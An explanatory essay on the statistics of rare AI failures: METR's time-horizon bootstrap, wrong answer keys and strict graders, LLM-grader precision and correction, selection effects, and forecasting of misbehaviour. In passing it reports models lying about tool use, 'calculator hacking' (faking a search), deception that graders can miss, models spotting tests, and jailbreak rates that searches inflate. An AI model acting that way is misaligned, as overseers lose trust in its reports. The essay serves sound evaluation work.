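METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the bootstrap for a figure that has no simple formula. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's *50% time horizon* as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. If a task takes a human time t, METR models the probability of success as

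p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families. Each family has between one and 20 similar tasks, and a model typically attempts each task eight times. METR's hierarchical bootstrap resamples families, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts at each chosen task, and refits the curve. Resampling families first avoids treating similar tasks as independent. METR estimates that the whole analysis takes roughly 300,000 curve fits, most of them for the intervals.

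METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is so wide because the model has nearly saturated the task suite.

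Having few failures makes the bootstrap interval too narrow for a plain failure rate, but for a time horizon it makes the upper limit very high. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and only failures on long tasks can locate that point. If a resample leaves out most of those failures, its curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours is an extrapolation. If a model completed every task, no resample would contain a failure and the procedure couldn't give a finite horizon.

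A few failures on easy tasks can also raise a model's 50% time horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. METR chooses the curve that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the results' probabilities. A failure contributes −6.9 to this sum if the curve gives it a probability of 0.1%, but only −0.7 if the curve gives it 50%. A few failures on easy tasks therefore make the fitted curve flatter, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. By METR's formula, the original curve implies a failure rate of about 2% on a one-minute task, and the curve fitted to the altered results implies about 0.3%.

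In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was using at the time. METR updated its measurements again in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version adds tasks that would take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

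### What more resamples cannot repair

Drawing more resamples reduces only the noise from resampling. With one failure in 1,000 runs, a million resamples still give an upper limit of 0.3%.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, raising the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR (2026) reports significantly tighter intervals for recent models as a result. Even then, a few tasks could have a large effect. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and METR traced the difference to a handful of machine learning research tasks on which the model had done well.

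Resampling also cannot reveal an error that affects every resample equally. METR discovered in early 2026 that a setting in its software had made all of its curves too flat. Every resample went through the same software, so the intervals could not have exposed the mistake. Correcting it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The assumed shape of the curve is another such problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's formula treats the two steps as equally hard in the original data and in every resample.

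The human times are also uncertain, but METR treats them as known when it computes its intervals. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by a modest 14%, but this covers only random error. If the human times were all too high, or all too low, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

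Three other methods can help when the simple percentile bootstrap is inadequate:

- **BCa**, short for bias-corrected and accelerated, moves the cut-off points away from 2.5% and 97.5% to allow for bias and skew. It is worth using when there are perhaps dozens of independent failures and the figure of interest has a lopsided distribution. With no failures, all resamples are identical and there is nothing to correct.
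- **The parametric bootstrap** simulates new data from a fitted model instead of redrawing the old data. For a plain failure rate with independent runs, this changes nothing, since both versions produce the same binomial counts. It can help with a maximum, because a fitted distribution can produce scores higher than any observed, but the answer depends on whether that distribution is right about the extremes.
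- **Bayesian hierarchical models**, like the one that Bowyer and colleagues used for grouped tests, assume that the failure rates of the families come from a common distribution. Families with little data then borrow information from the others. The choice of prior still matters a great deal when failures are very few.

Sharing information can help outside a Bayesian model too. METR tested different curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on that family. The version that predicted best gave all AI models the same slope, β, instead of estimating a separate one for each. For Opus 4.6, this version implies a time horizon of a little over 8 hours, compared with 12 hours in the standard analysis.

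A Bayesian model can still leave out an important source of uncertainty. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* describes a model that, unlike METR's, allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. But the model also treats the times humans take to complete the tasks as known, and its author warns that the resulting intervals are too narrow.

None of these methods would let METR measure a 99% time horizon with its present tasks. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. By the rule of three, 300 is also the number of runs without a failure needed for an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. The share of broken tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and METR would put every model's 99% time horizon at zero.

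## When a recorded failure is the answer key's or the grader's mistake

Broken tasks are a problem for every test of a highly accurate model, not just METR's. The rate of mistakes in answer keys and grading does not fall as models improve, so these mistakes eventually make up most of the recorded failures.

### Wrong answer keys

Suppose that 2% of the keys in a 2,000-item test are wrong and that the model really fails on 0.5% of the items. It then gives about 10 wrong answers. It also gives the right answer to nearly all of the 40 items with wrong keys, and the test counts each of those as a failure. About 80% of the 50 recorded failures are therefore the key's mistakes. If a share e of the keys is wrong, the model fails at a rate f whether or not the key is right, and the test records every real failure, then the key's share of the recorded failures is

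e(1 − f) / [e(1 − f) + f]

With 2% of keys wrong, this gives:

| True failure rate | Real failures in 2,000 items | False failures from wrong keys | Share of recorded failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 36 | 15% |
| 1% | 20 | 40 | 66% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 40 | 95% |

Wrong keys also make accurate models look more alike than they are, because they all "fail" on the same items.

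*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) measured how label errors are concentrated among failures. The study collected pairs of image questions that a model had got wrong, and an audit of 100 of these pairs found 37 wrong labels. On pairs chosen without regard to failure, the author's own answers differed from the labels only 16.6% of the time. Training the model on the unchecked failures lowered its accuracy on a separately labelled test from 87.4% to 80.8%.

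Even when the answer key is correct, an overly strict grading program can mark a correct answer as a failure. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such programs, rule-based checkers accept on average only 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics. At those rates, a model that never made a mistake would have a recorded failure rate of 7% to 14%. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the key only in language, formatting or notation.

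### What benchmark audits have found

Vendrow and colleagues cleaned their fifteen benchmarks by giving each question to several leading models and inspecting by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. Some questions had wrong keys, and others were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One arithmetic question mentioned 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but the answer in the key was 2. Another contradicted itself by putting cows into ten stalls and then into twenty.

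The researchers removed 662 of 3,662 questions. More than half of these came from a single image benchmark, but they also removed 10% of the text questions. Across the fourteen text benchmarks, the average model had 216 recorded failures before the revision and 81 after it, so about five in eight were due to flaws in the benchmarks. That share was 77% on one set of arithmetic problems, 48% on GSM8K (a popular set of grade-school maths problems), 5% on high-school mathematics, and zero on two sets of program-generated logic puzzles.

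Some of the real failures that remained were strange. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that a school trip needed 737 buses, then rounded this whole number up to 738. Three other models, asked which of two events happened second, usually named the first. When Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions of this form, each of the three failed on over 85% of them.

Inspecting every item that any model fails is slow, so later audits used statistics to decide which questions to inspect. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, started from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. This makes sense if the test measures a single ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, z, so that

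P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Models that get one question right should be more likely to get any other question right. A question that correlates weakly or negatively with the rest is suspicious, because stronger models may be doing worse on it.

Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed flaws in as many as 84% of those from a single benchmark. Stanford's *Researchers work to squash ‘fantastic bugs’ hidden in AI benchmarks* wrongly presents this maximum as the result across all nine. Many flaws were in the grading. On one GSM8K question, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The method for finding suspicious questions needs results from a varied set of models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations.

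Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a more flexible formula on 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks:

P(match with key) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, and c is the chance of matching the key by guessing. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would match the key, which should be close to 1 if the key is right. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the item if the curve with d = 0 fitted better, which means that stronger models tend to disagree with the key more often.

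GPT-5.4, combining the assessments of several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 items with the strongest signal had wrong keys. The 95% therefore measures agreement with strong models, whose disagreement with the key was also the reason the items were flagged. Simply counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key did almost as well, at 91.5%.

Programming benchmarks use hidden tests instead of answer keys, and the tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a 500-task benchmark in which three engineers had already vetted each task. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing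 from the task description, such as a particular function name. The roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and the best model at the time was failing 19% of the tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

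Harder questions have the same problem, since their answer keys are harder to get right. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raised scores by 7 to 10 percentage points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the faulty items.

Some items have no clear right answer. For *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three lexicographers check contested items in a test of which dictionary sense a word has in context. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. But on the hard items, agreement among the lexicographers was only 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model marked wrong on such an item may have given an answer that another expert would choose.

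### When most recorded failures are real

Label errors do not always account for most recorded failures. *PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) tested systems that send customer messages in twelve languages to one of three departments. One language model wrote the messages and their labels, and a model from another family disagreed with 9 of the 322 labels. The best system made 11 recorded errors, only 2 of them on messages with disputed labels. Even if both of those labels were wrong, most of the system's recorded errors would be real.

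The best system still failed more often on the disputed items (2 of 9, or 22%) than on the rest (3%). The count of 2 may also be too low. The system's training examples came from the same language model that wrote the test labels, so it could have learned to reproduce that model's mistakes, which the test would count as correct. A multilingual system without this training matched the label on only one of the nine disputed items, compared with seven for the best system, though the multilingual system's general weakness may explain part of the gap.

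Both PolyRoute and the logic puzzles suggest that the share of false failures depends heavily on how the benchmark was made.

### Graders and rare behaviour

Behaviour such as deception or an unauthorised act usually has no answer key, so researchers use a language model as a grader to read each run and flag the suspicious ones. The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean runs it leaves unflagged.

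Suppose the behaviour occurs in 1 run in 10,000, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million runs, the grader flags 90 of the 100 real cases. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 clean runs, or about 1,000. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are right, is 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. The flagged rate of 0.11% is eleven times the true rate, although the grader is wrong on only about one run in a thousand. For at least half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag at most 0.009% of clean runs.

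Precision this low occurs in practice. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a human reviewer confirmed only 16.4% of the cases that one of the study's detectors flagged.

A grader that misreads a transcript once is likely to misread it the same way again, so rerunning it on the flagged runs and requiring two flags can leave many false alarms. If two judgements of the same run were independent, this would cut the false alarms from 1,000 to about one, and 99% of the remaining flags would be right. If the correlation between them is 0.5, about 500 false alarms remain and only 15% of the remaining flags are right.

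Zhang and Martinez (2025) measured this correlation in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* by having seven models judge 250 answers ten times each under three different prompts. On the set in which half the answers were correct, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93. By the design effect formula for repeated runs, ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and no number of repeats could have been equivalent to more than two.

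A standard statistical model treats repeated judgements as independent. Because it ignored the correlation between them, its 95% interval for the rate at which graders accepted wrong answers missed the value calculated from human labels in all 42 combinations of grader, prompt and question set. A second opinion is worth more if it comes from a person or from a grader that doesn't tend to make the same mistakes.

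### Correcting the rate for grader error

If we know how often the grader errs, we can correct the flagged rate without knowing which flags are wrong. Let π be the true failure rate and p the share of runs that the grader flags. Flags come from real failures and from false alarms, so

p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

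π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, p is 0.00109. The numerator is 0.00109 − 0.001 = 0.00009 and the denominator is 0.899, so the formula recovers the true rate of 0.0001.

But nobody knows the grader's specificity exactly. If it is 99.9% and the analyst estimates it as 99.95%, the corrected rate is more than six times the true rate. If the estimate is 99.88%, the corrected rate is negative. An analyst who checks the grader on 10,000 clean runs will typically misjudge its specificity by about 0.03 percentage points, which throws the corrected rate off by 3.5 times the true rate. Reducing that error to half the true rate would require people to label about half a million clean runs.

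Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate that includes this uncertainty. With s for sensitivity and c for specificity, it is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + π² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

where n is the number of runs in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean runs and real failures that people have labelled. When π is tiny, the term with m₁ almost vanishes, so most of the labels should go to clean runs. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first and using the results to divide the rest. In one of their examples, about 200 labels give an interval ten percentage points wide. That may be good enough for an outcome that occurs 30% of the time, but not for one that occurs 0.5% of the time.

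*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) gives an extreme case. For one product catalogue, it estimated the specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The formula also fails if the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food orders. The agent's automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human review confirmed 23 defects. With p = 0, the corrected rate is zero or negative, whatever the sensitivity. This happened mainly because the software that decided whether a conversation passed never read the grader's notes. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader had noted a suspected bug in 125. The relevant sensitivity is therefore that of the whole process that records failures, not just of the language model inside it.

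The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in the labelled sample and in the test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a specificity of 96.8%, measured on comparisons that involved AI-written reviews, to correct results for human reviews as well. It called this assumption "plausible but untested".

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the Rogan–Gladen correction can be badly wrong when used to compare two models. He measures a grader's quality by J, the denominator of the correction formula, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error in the numerator about elevenfold. In one case, correcting both models with the same error rates made the better model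 look worse, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

### Which runs people should check

When failures are rare, it is often better to have people check the grader's verdicts in the test itself. The analyst separates flagged runs from unflagged ones, reviews a random sample of each, and weights the results by the size of the groups:

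estimated rate = (flagged share of all runs) × (failure rate among reviewed flagged runs) + (unflagged share) × (failure rate among reviewed unflagged runs)

This works even if the grader is poor, because it doesn't use a sensitivity or specificity measured elsewhere. But the weights are essential. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) deliberately oversampled translations that looked risky, and 6.9% of the sample had major errors. After weighting, the estimate for the full collection was 2.9%.

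Researchers who want real failures to study should mostly review flagged runs. If they want to estimate the overall failure rate, the standard rule is to divide reviews between the flagged and unflagged groups in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. In the example with a million runs, about 91% of the reviews would go to the 998,910 unflagged runs, which include the ten missed failures.

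Even then, the estimate can be very unstable. If people review all 1,090 flagged runs and 300 unflagged ones, they will most likely find 90 failures among the flagged runs and none among the unflagged ones. But by the rule of three, finding no failures in those 300 only shows that there are fewer than about 10,000 missed failures. If one of the 300 were a failure, it would represent 3,330 unflagged runs, and the estimated total would jump from 90 to about 3,400.

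*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) had this problem. Its reviewers aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, but they struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and the sensitivity estimates had wide intervals.

It can help to check a third group, borderline runs, because missed failures are more likely there than among runs the grader considered clearly clean. For each of its graders, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checked four flagged, three unflagged and three borderline runs and weighted the results by group size. Ten runs are too few to measure a low error rate, but they can reveal a badly written rubric or a careless reviewer. One grader and the human reviewer disagreed on three of ten runs, and the study concluded that the human had misread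 the rubric.

Reviewers should also not see the grader's verdict before giving their own. The review form in the study of product recommendations showed the verdict, which makes reviewers more likely to agree with it, according to the study itself.

### Rechecking only the recorded failures

Most of the benchmark audits started from items that models had failed. This is efficient, but it biases the failure rate downwards. Rechecking the 20 recorded failures on the made-up test can lower the count but not raise it, because any wrong answers among the 1,980 marked correct remain uncounted. Even if reviewers read 200 of those 1,980 at random and found no mistakes, there could still be about 30 missed failures in the whole test, more than the 20 recorded.

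Wrong answers can pass for several reasons. Models may all read an ambiguous question the way its author did, which is why Vendrow and colleagues describe their count of faulty questions as a lower bound. Truong and colleagues later found 16 more faulty questions in GSM8K. A programming test may also check too little, so that an incomplete solution passes. For 9.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers who reviewed them named this as the main fault more often than any other.

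A model can also pass a broken task because it has seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve as written. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description omitted. The model had learned about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark did not cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently.

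Statistical flagging also misses faulty items. Land and Bikel found wrong or debatable keys in 81% of their 874 flagged items and 3% of the unflagged ones. But there were about 18,000 unflagged items, so the method missed roughly 550 faulty items while catching about 700. Land and Bikel had set aside another 1,685 items on which every ordinary language model gave the same answer, because such items carry no information about which models are stronger.

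Rechecking only recorded failures is most misleading when a developer does it for just one of the models being compared. Suppose that an old and a new model each have 20 recorded failures, ten of them caused by the same wrong answer keys. If the developer rechecks only the new model's failures, its count falls to ten and it seems twice as reliable as the old one. The developer should correct the keys and score both models again on every item.

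## How failures are found and what that does to the sample

Suppose the checks leave 20 real failures. What an analyst can learn from them still depends on how they were found. If they turned up in a random sample of 2,000 items, the analyst can estimate the failure rate in the population those items were drawn from. If a researcher spent a week hunting for them, they show that the model can fail in these ways, but not how often it does. A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises when the way cases entered the data is related to what the analyst wants to measure.

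### Sampling and searching

Researchers search for failures by writing prompts meant to provoke them, or by rewriting a scenario until the model misbehaves. One success shows that the behaviour is possible. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, accept such an "existence proof" as a proper use of adversarial testing, but object to comparing success rates from searches of different lengths.

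In one of their examples, a study reported that its method of getting a chat model to comply with harmful requests worked on 89% of requests, and a rival method on 31%. But the first method collected 392 answers to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the rival got a single answer. If one answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is

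1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%

The figures of 89% and 31% therefore cannot show which method is better.

Running the same prompt many times can uncover failures without clever wording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, the grader flagged at least one answer as harmful for 74% of the requests. For many requests, then, the *elicitation probability* (the probability that one fixed prompt produces the behaviour on a single run) was low but not zero. Some of the 74% may be grading errors, though. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests even if the model never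 complied.

Rewording a prompt can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, Phi-4's estimated elicitation probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the contrast, but fresh samples from the worst paraphrases agreed with the estimates. A researcher who reports only the worst wording shows what the model can be led to do but not how it usually responds to people making the same request.

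When a paper publishes striking transcripts without saying how many runs produced them, readers can't estimate the failure rate, because ten alarming transcripts could have come from 20 runs or 20,000. The transcripts are probably not typical of the failures either, since authors tend to pick the clearest or strangest ones. Readers need to know how many prompts and runs the researchers tried, when they stopped and how they chose what to print. Even with that information, a transcript is not enough to establish why the model acted as it did.

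A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. The rule of three does not apply, because the prompts are not a random sample of real use. The result shows only that these methods found none within this budget.

### Stopping at the first failure

Searches usually end when they succeed, and this biases the failure rate even if every run uses a randomly drawn item. Suppose a researcher tests a model until the first failure, on run N, and reports a rate of 1/N. If the true rate is p, the average reported rate is

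p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

Researchers who test a model until it first fails, then report one divided by the number of runs as its failure rate, will overestimate that rate on average. If the true rate is 1%, the average reported rate is about 4.7%. About one researcher in ten would see a failure within the first ten runs and report a rate of at least 10%. The exaggeration grows as failures get rarer. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average reported rate is about seven times too high.

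The bias shrinks if the researcher decides in advance to continue until k failures have occurred. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1945 that for two or more failures, the estimate (k − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the total number of runs, is correct on average. If the fifth failure comes on run 480, this estimate is 0.84%, while the naive rate of 5/480 is 1.04%. With only one failure, a range is better than a single estimate. A first failure on run 69 gives an exact 95% interval from 0.04% to 5.3%.

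Stopping a test at a convenient moment can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer restarts the count after every failure and stops at 300 clean runs in a row. By the rule of three, those runs would give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. But a model that fails exactly 1% of the time will eventually reach that streak, after about 1,900 runs and 19 failures on average.

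### Regression to the mean

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of failing on an item each time it runs. On 10,000 items, it fails about 100 times. If the developer then makes an adjustment that has no effect and reruns only those 100 items, about one will fail again, so the adjustment will appear to have removed 99% of the failures. Rerunning the other 9,900 items would produce about 99 failures, so the overall rate is still 1%.

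This is *regression to the mean*. Cases that someone selects for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time, because chance helped to make them extreme. How far they fall back depends on how much the items differ. If the failure probabilities of the items have mean μ and variance σ², and the model has not changed, then items that failed once will fail again at a rate of

μ + σ²/μ

In the example, all items have the same probability of failing, so σ² is zero and the rate is 1%. Suppose instead that 50 items always fail, 5,000 fail 1% of the time and the rest never fail. The first test still gives about 100 failures, but about half of them recur, so the developer would see an apparent improvement of 50%.

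The remedy is to rerun the unchanged model on the same selected items. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains*, a study of whether models can improve by training on their own answers. They collected 128 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 60 competition mathematics problems, and the model never solved 25 of them. In a second round, with no training in between, it solved seven of those 25, each exactly once. One published measure of self-improvement would count these seven as new abilities, giving the unchanged model a gain of 28%.

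Requiring at least two correct answers removed all seven but did not fully fix the problem. When Xu and colleagues made 110 comparisons among eleven evaluations of the untrained model, it still appeared to solve 5.8% of the unsolved problems under the stricter rule. Under the looser rule, the versions trained on their own answers gained between 17% and 36%, within the range that the untrained model produced by chance. A version trained on a stronger model's answers gained 55% to 67%, well outside that range. Xu and colleagues recommend pooling many evaluations of the starting model, 1,408 answers per problem in their case, and testing each problem against the pooled rate.

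The same bias affects the top of a leaderboard, because the model that ranks first has usually benefited from luck as well as ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) checks a correction for this by ranking models on a random half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half, 200 times per benchmark. Failure analysts can similarly select items using one set of runs and measure their failure rate on a separate set of runs.

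### Test sets built from an earlier model's failures

Developers often turn one model's failures into a test for the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a benchmark built around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.5 produced disallowed harassment in 17.8% of these cases. OpenAI estimated the rate in ordinary ChatGPT traffic at 0.056% of replies, about 300 times lower.

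Comparing a new model's results with the old model's original failures favors the new model because of regression to the mean. Rerunning the old model on the same items removes this advantage, but the test still leaves out items that only the new model fails. Suppose each model always fails on 20 of 2,000 items, with none in common. On a test made of the old model's 20 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 100%, although they are equally reliable.

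*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined tests that keep mainly the questions one model gets wrong. The ranking of other models generally depended on which model was used as the filter. On two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, filtering with the strongest models left scores between about 35% and 45%, so close together that a few questions could change a model's rank. The filtered test can also be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter.

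Scoring models on items chosen using their own outputs is circular analysis, according to *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026). One remedy is to choose the items with one group of models and score a different group. Zheng and Yang did this in a study the paper cites, but nearly tied models from different families still swapped ranks more often on the chosen items than on random sets of similar difficulty. Tests built from old failures can show whether a developer has fixed known problems, but not how often the new model fails.

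### Forecasting failures from ordinary conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compared a random sample with prompts selected for difficulty. It gives the full results of OpenAI's simulations, in which a new model rewrites the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. The roughly 1.3 million conversations came from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. A grader based on GPT-5 looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about tool use.

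For the newest model, GPT-5.4, the team *preregistered* its forecasts, meaning that it fixed the hypotheses and the analysis in writing before seeing the data that would test them. It filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The team therefore made its final forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before the release.

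The easiest question was whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's hard prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%).

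This is encouraging, but 13 cases is a small sample, and most come from earlier releases that the team analysed in hindsight. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not indicate a direction of change. The two methods differed in only five cases, all favouring the simulation, which gives a p-value of 0.06 on a simple sign test.

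Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the simplest possible forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The data did not support this (p = 0.66). The team scored each forecast by

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of recorded failures in N replies. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count more probable. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. These are some of the rates, in recorded failures per 100,000 replies:

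| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by more than half, and they rose by a fifth. It had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less.

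A second hypothesis, that the simulation would predict rates better than the hard prompts, had a p-value of 0.047. The team does not treat this result as confirmatory because it found and corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The correction improved those forecasts. The p-value before correction was 0.006.

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies. An automated audit of about 700,000 conversations found none. This supports the hypothesis only if the audit would have detected any new kind that occurred at least ten times, which the team assumed.

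The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas a forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of 3.2. To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software environments. Differences between the two models' conversations accounted for an error of at most about a factor of 2.5 in any category.

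The conversations were a random sample from only those users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, conversations with attachments, and traffic from the API and the coding agent Codex. The simulation covered only one reply per conversation, so it could not show how a user and the new model would react to each other over several turns.

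The grader read the model's written reasoning, so it could miss deception that did not appear there. Because the team used the same grader for the forecasts and the outcomes, a consistent grading error could also leave a forecast looking accurate.

Another advantage of ordinary conversations over constructed tests is that models find them harder to recognise as tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. The figure for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. Public data can also be useful. In the sample of public chats that Sheahan and Carroll used, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in real use.

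None of this helps much with failures too rare to appear in the sample. For these, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias.

### Oversampling failures and reweighting them

*Importance sampling* is the standard way to do this. The analyst draws runs from a distribution Q, in which failures are common, instead of the population P. Each failure then counts in proportion to how much more or less likely it was under P than under Q:

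estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ f(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

Here n is the number of runs, f(x) is 1 if run x fails and 0 otherwise, and the ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the run's *weight*. The estimate is correct on average as long as every failure that can occur under P can also occur under Q.

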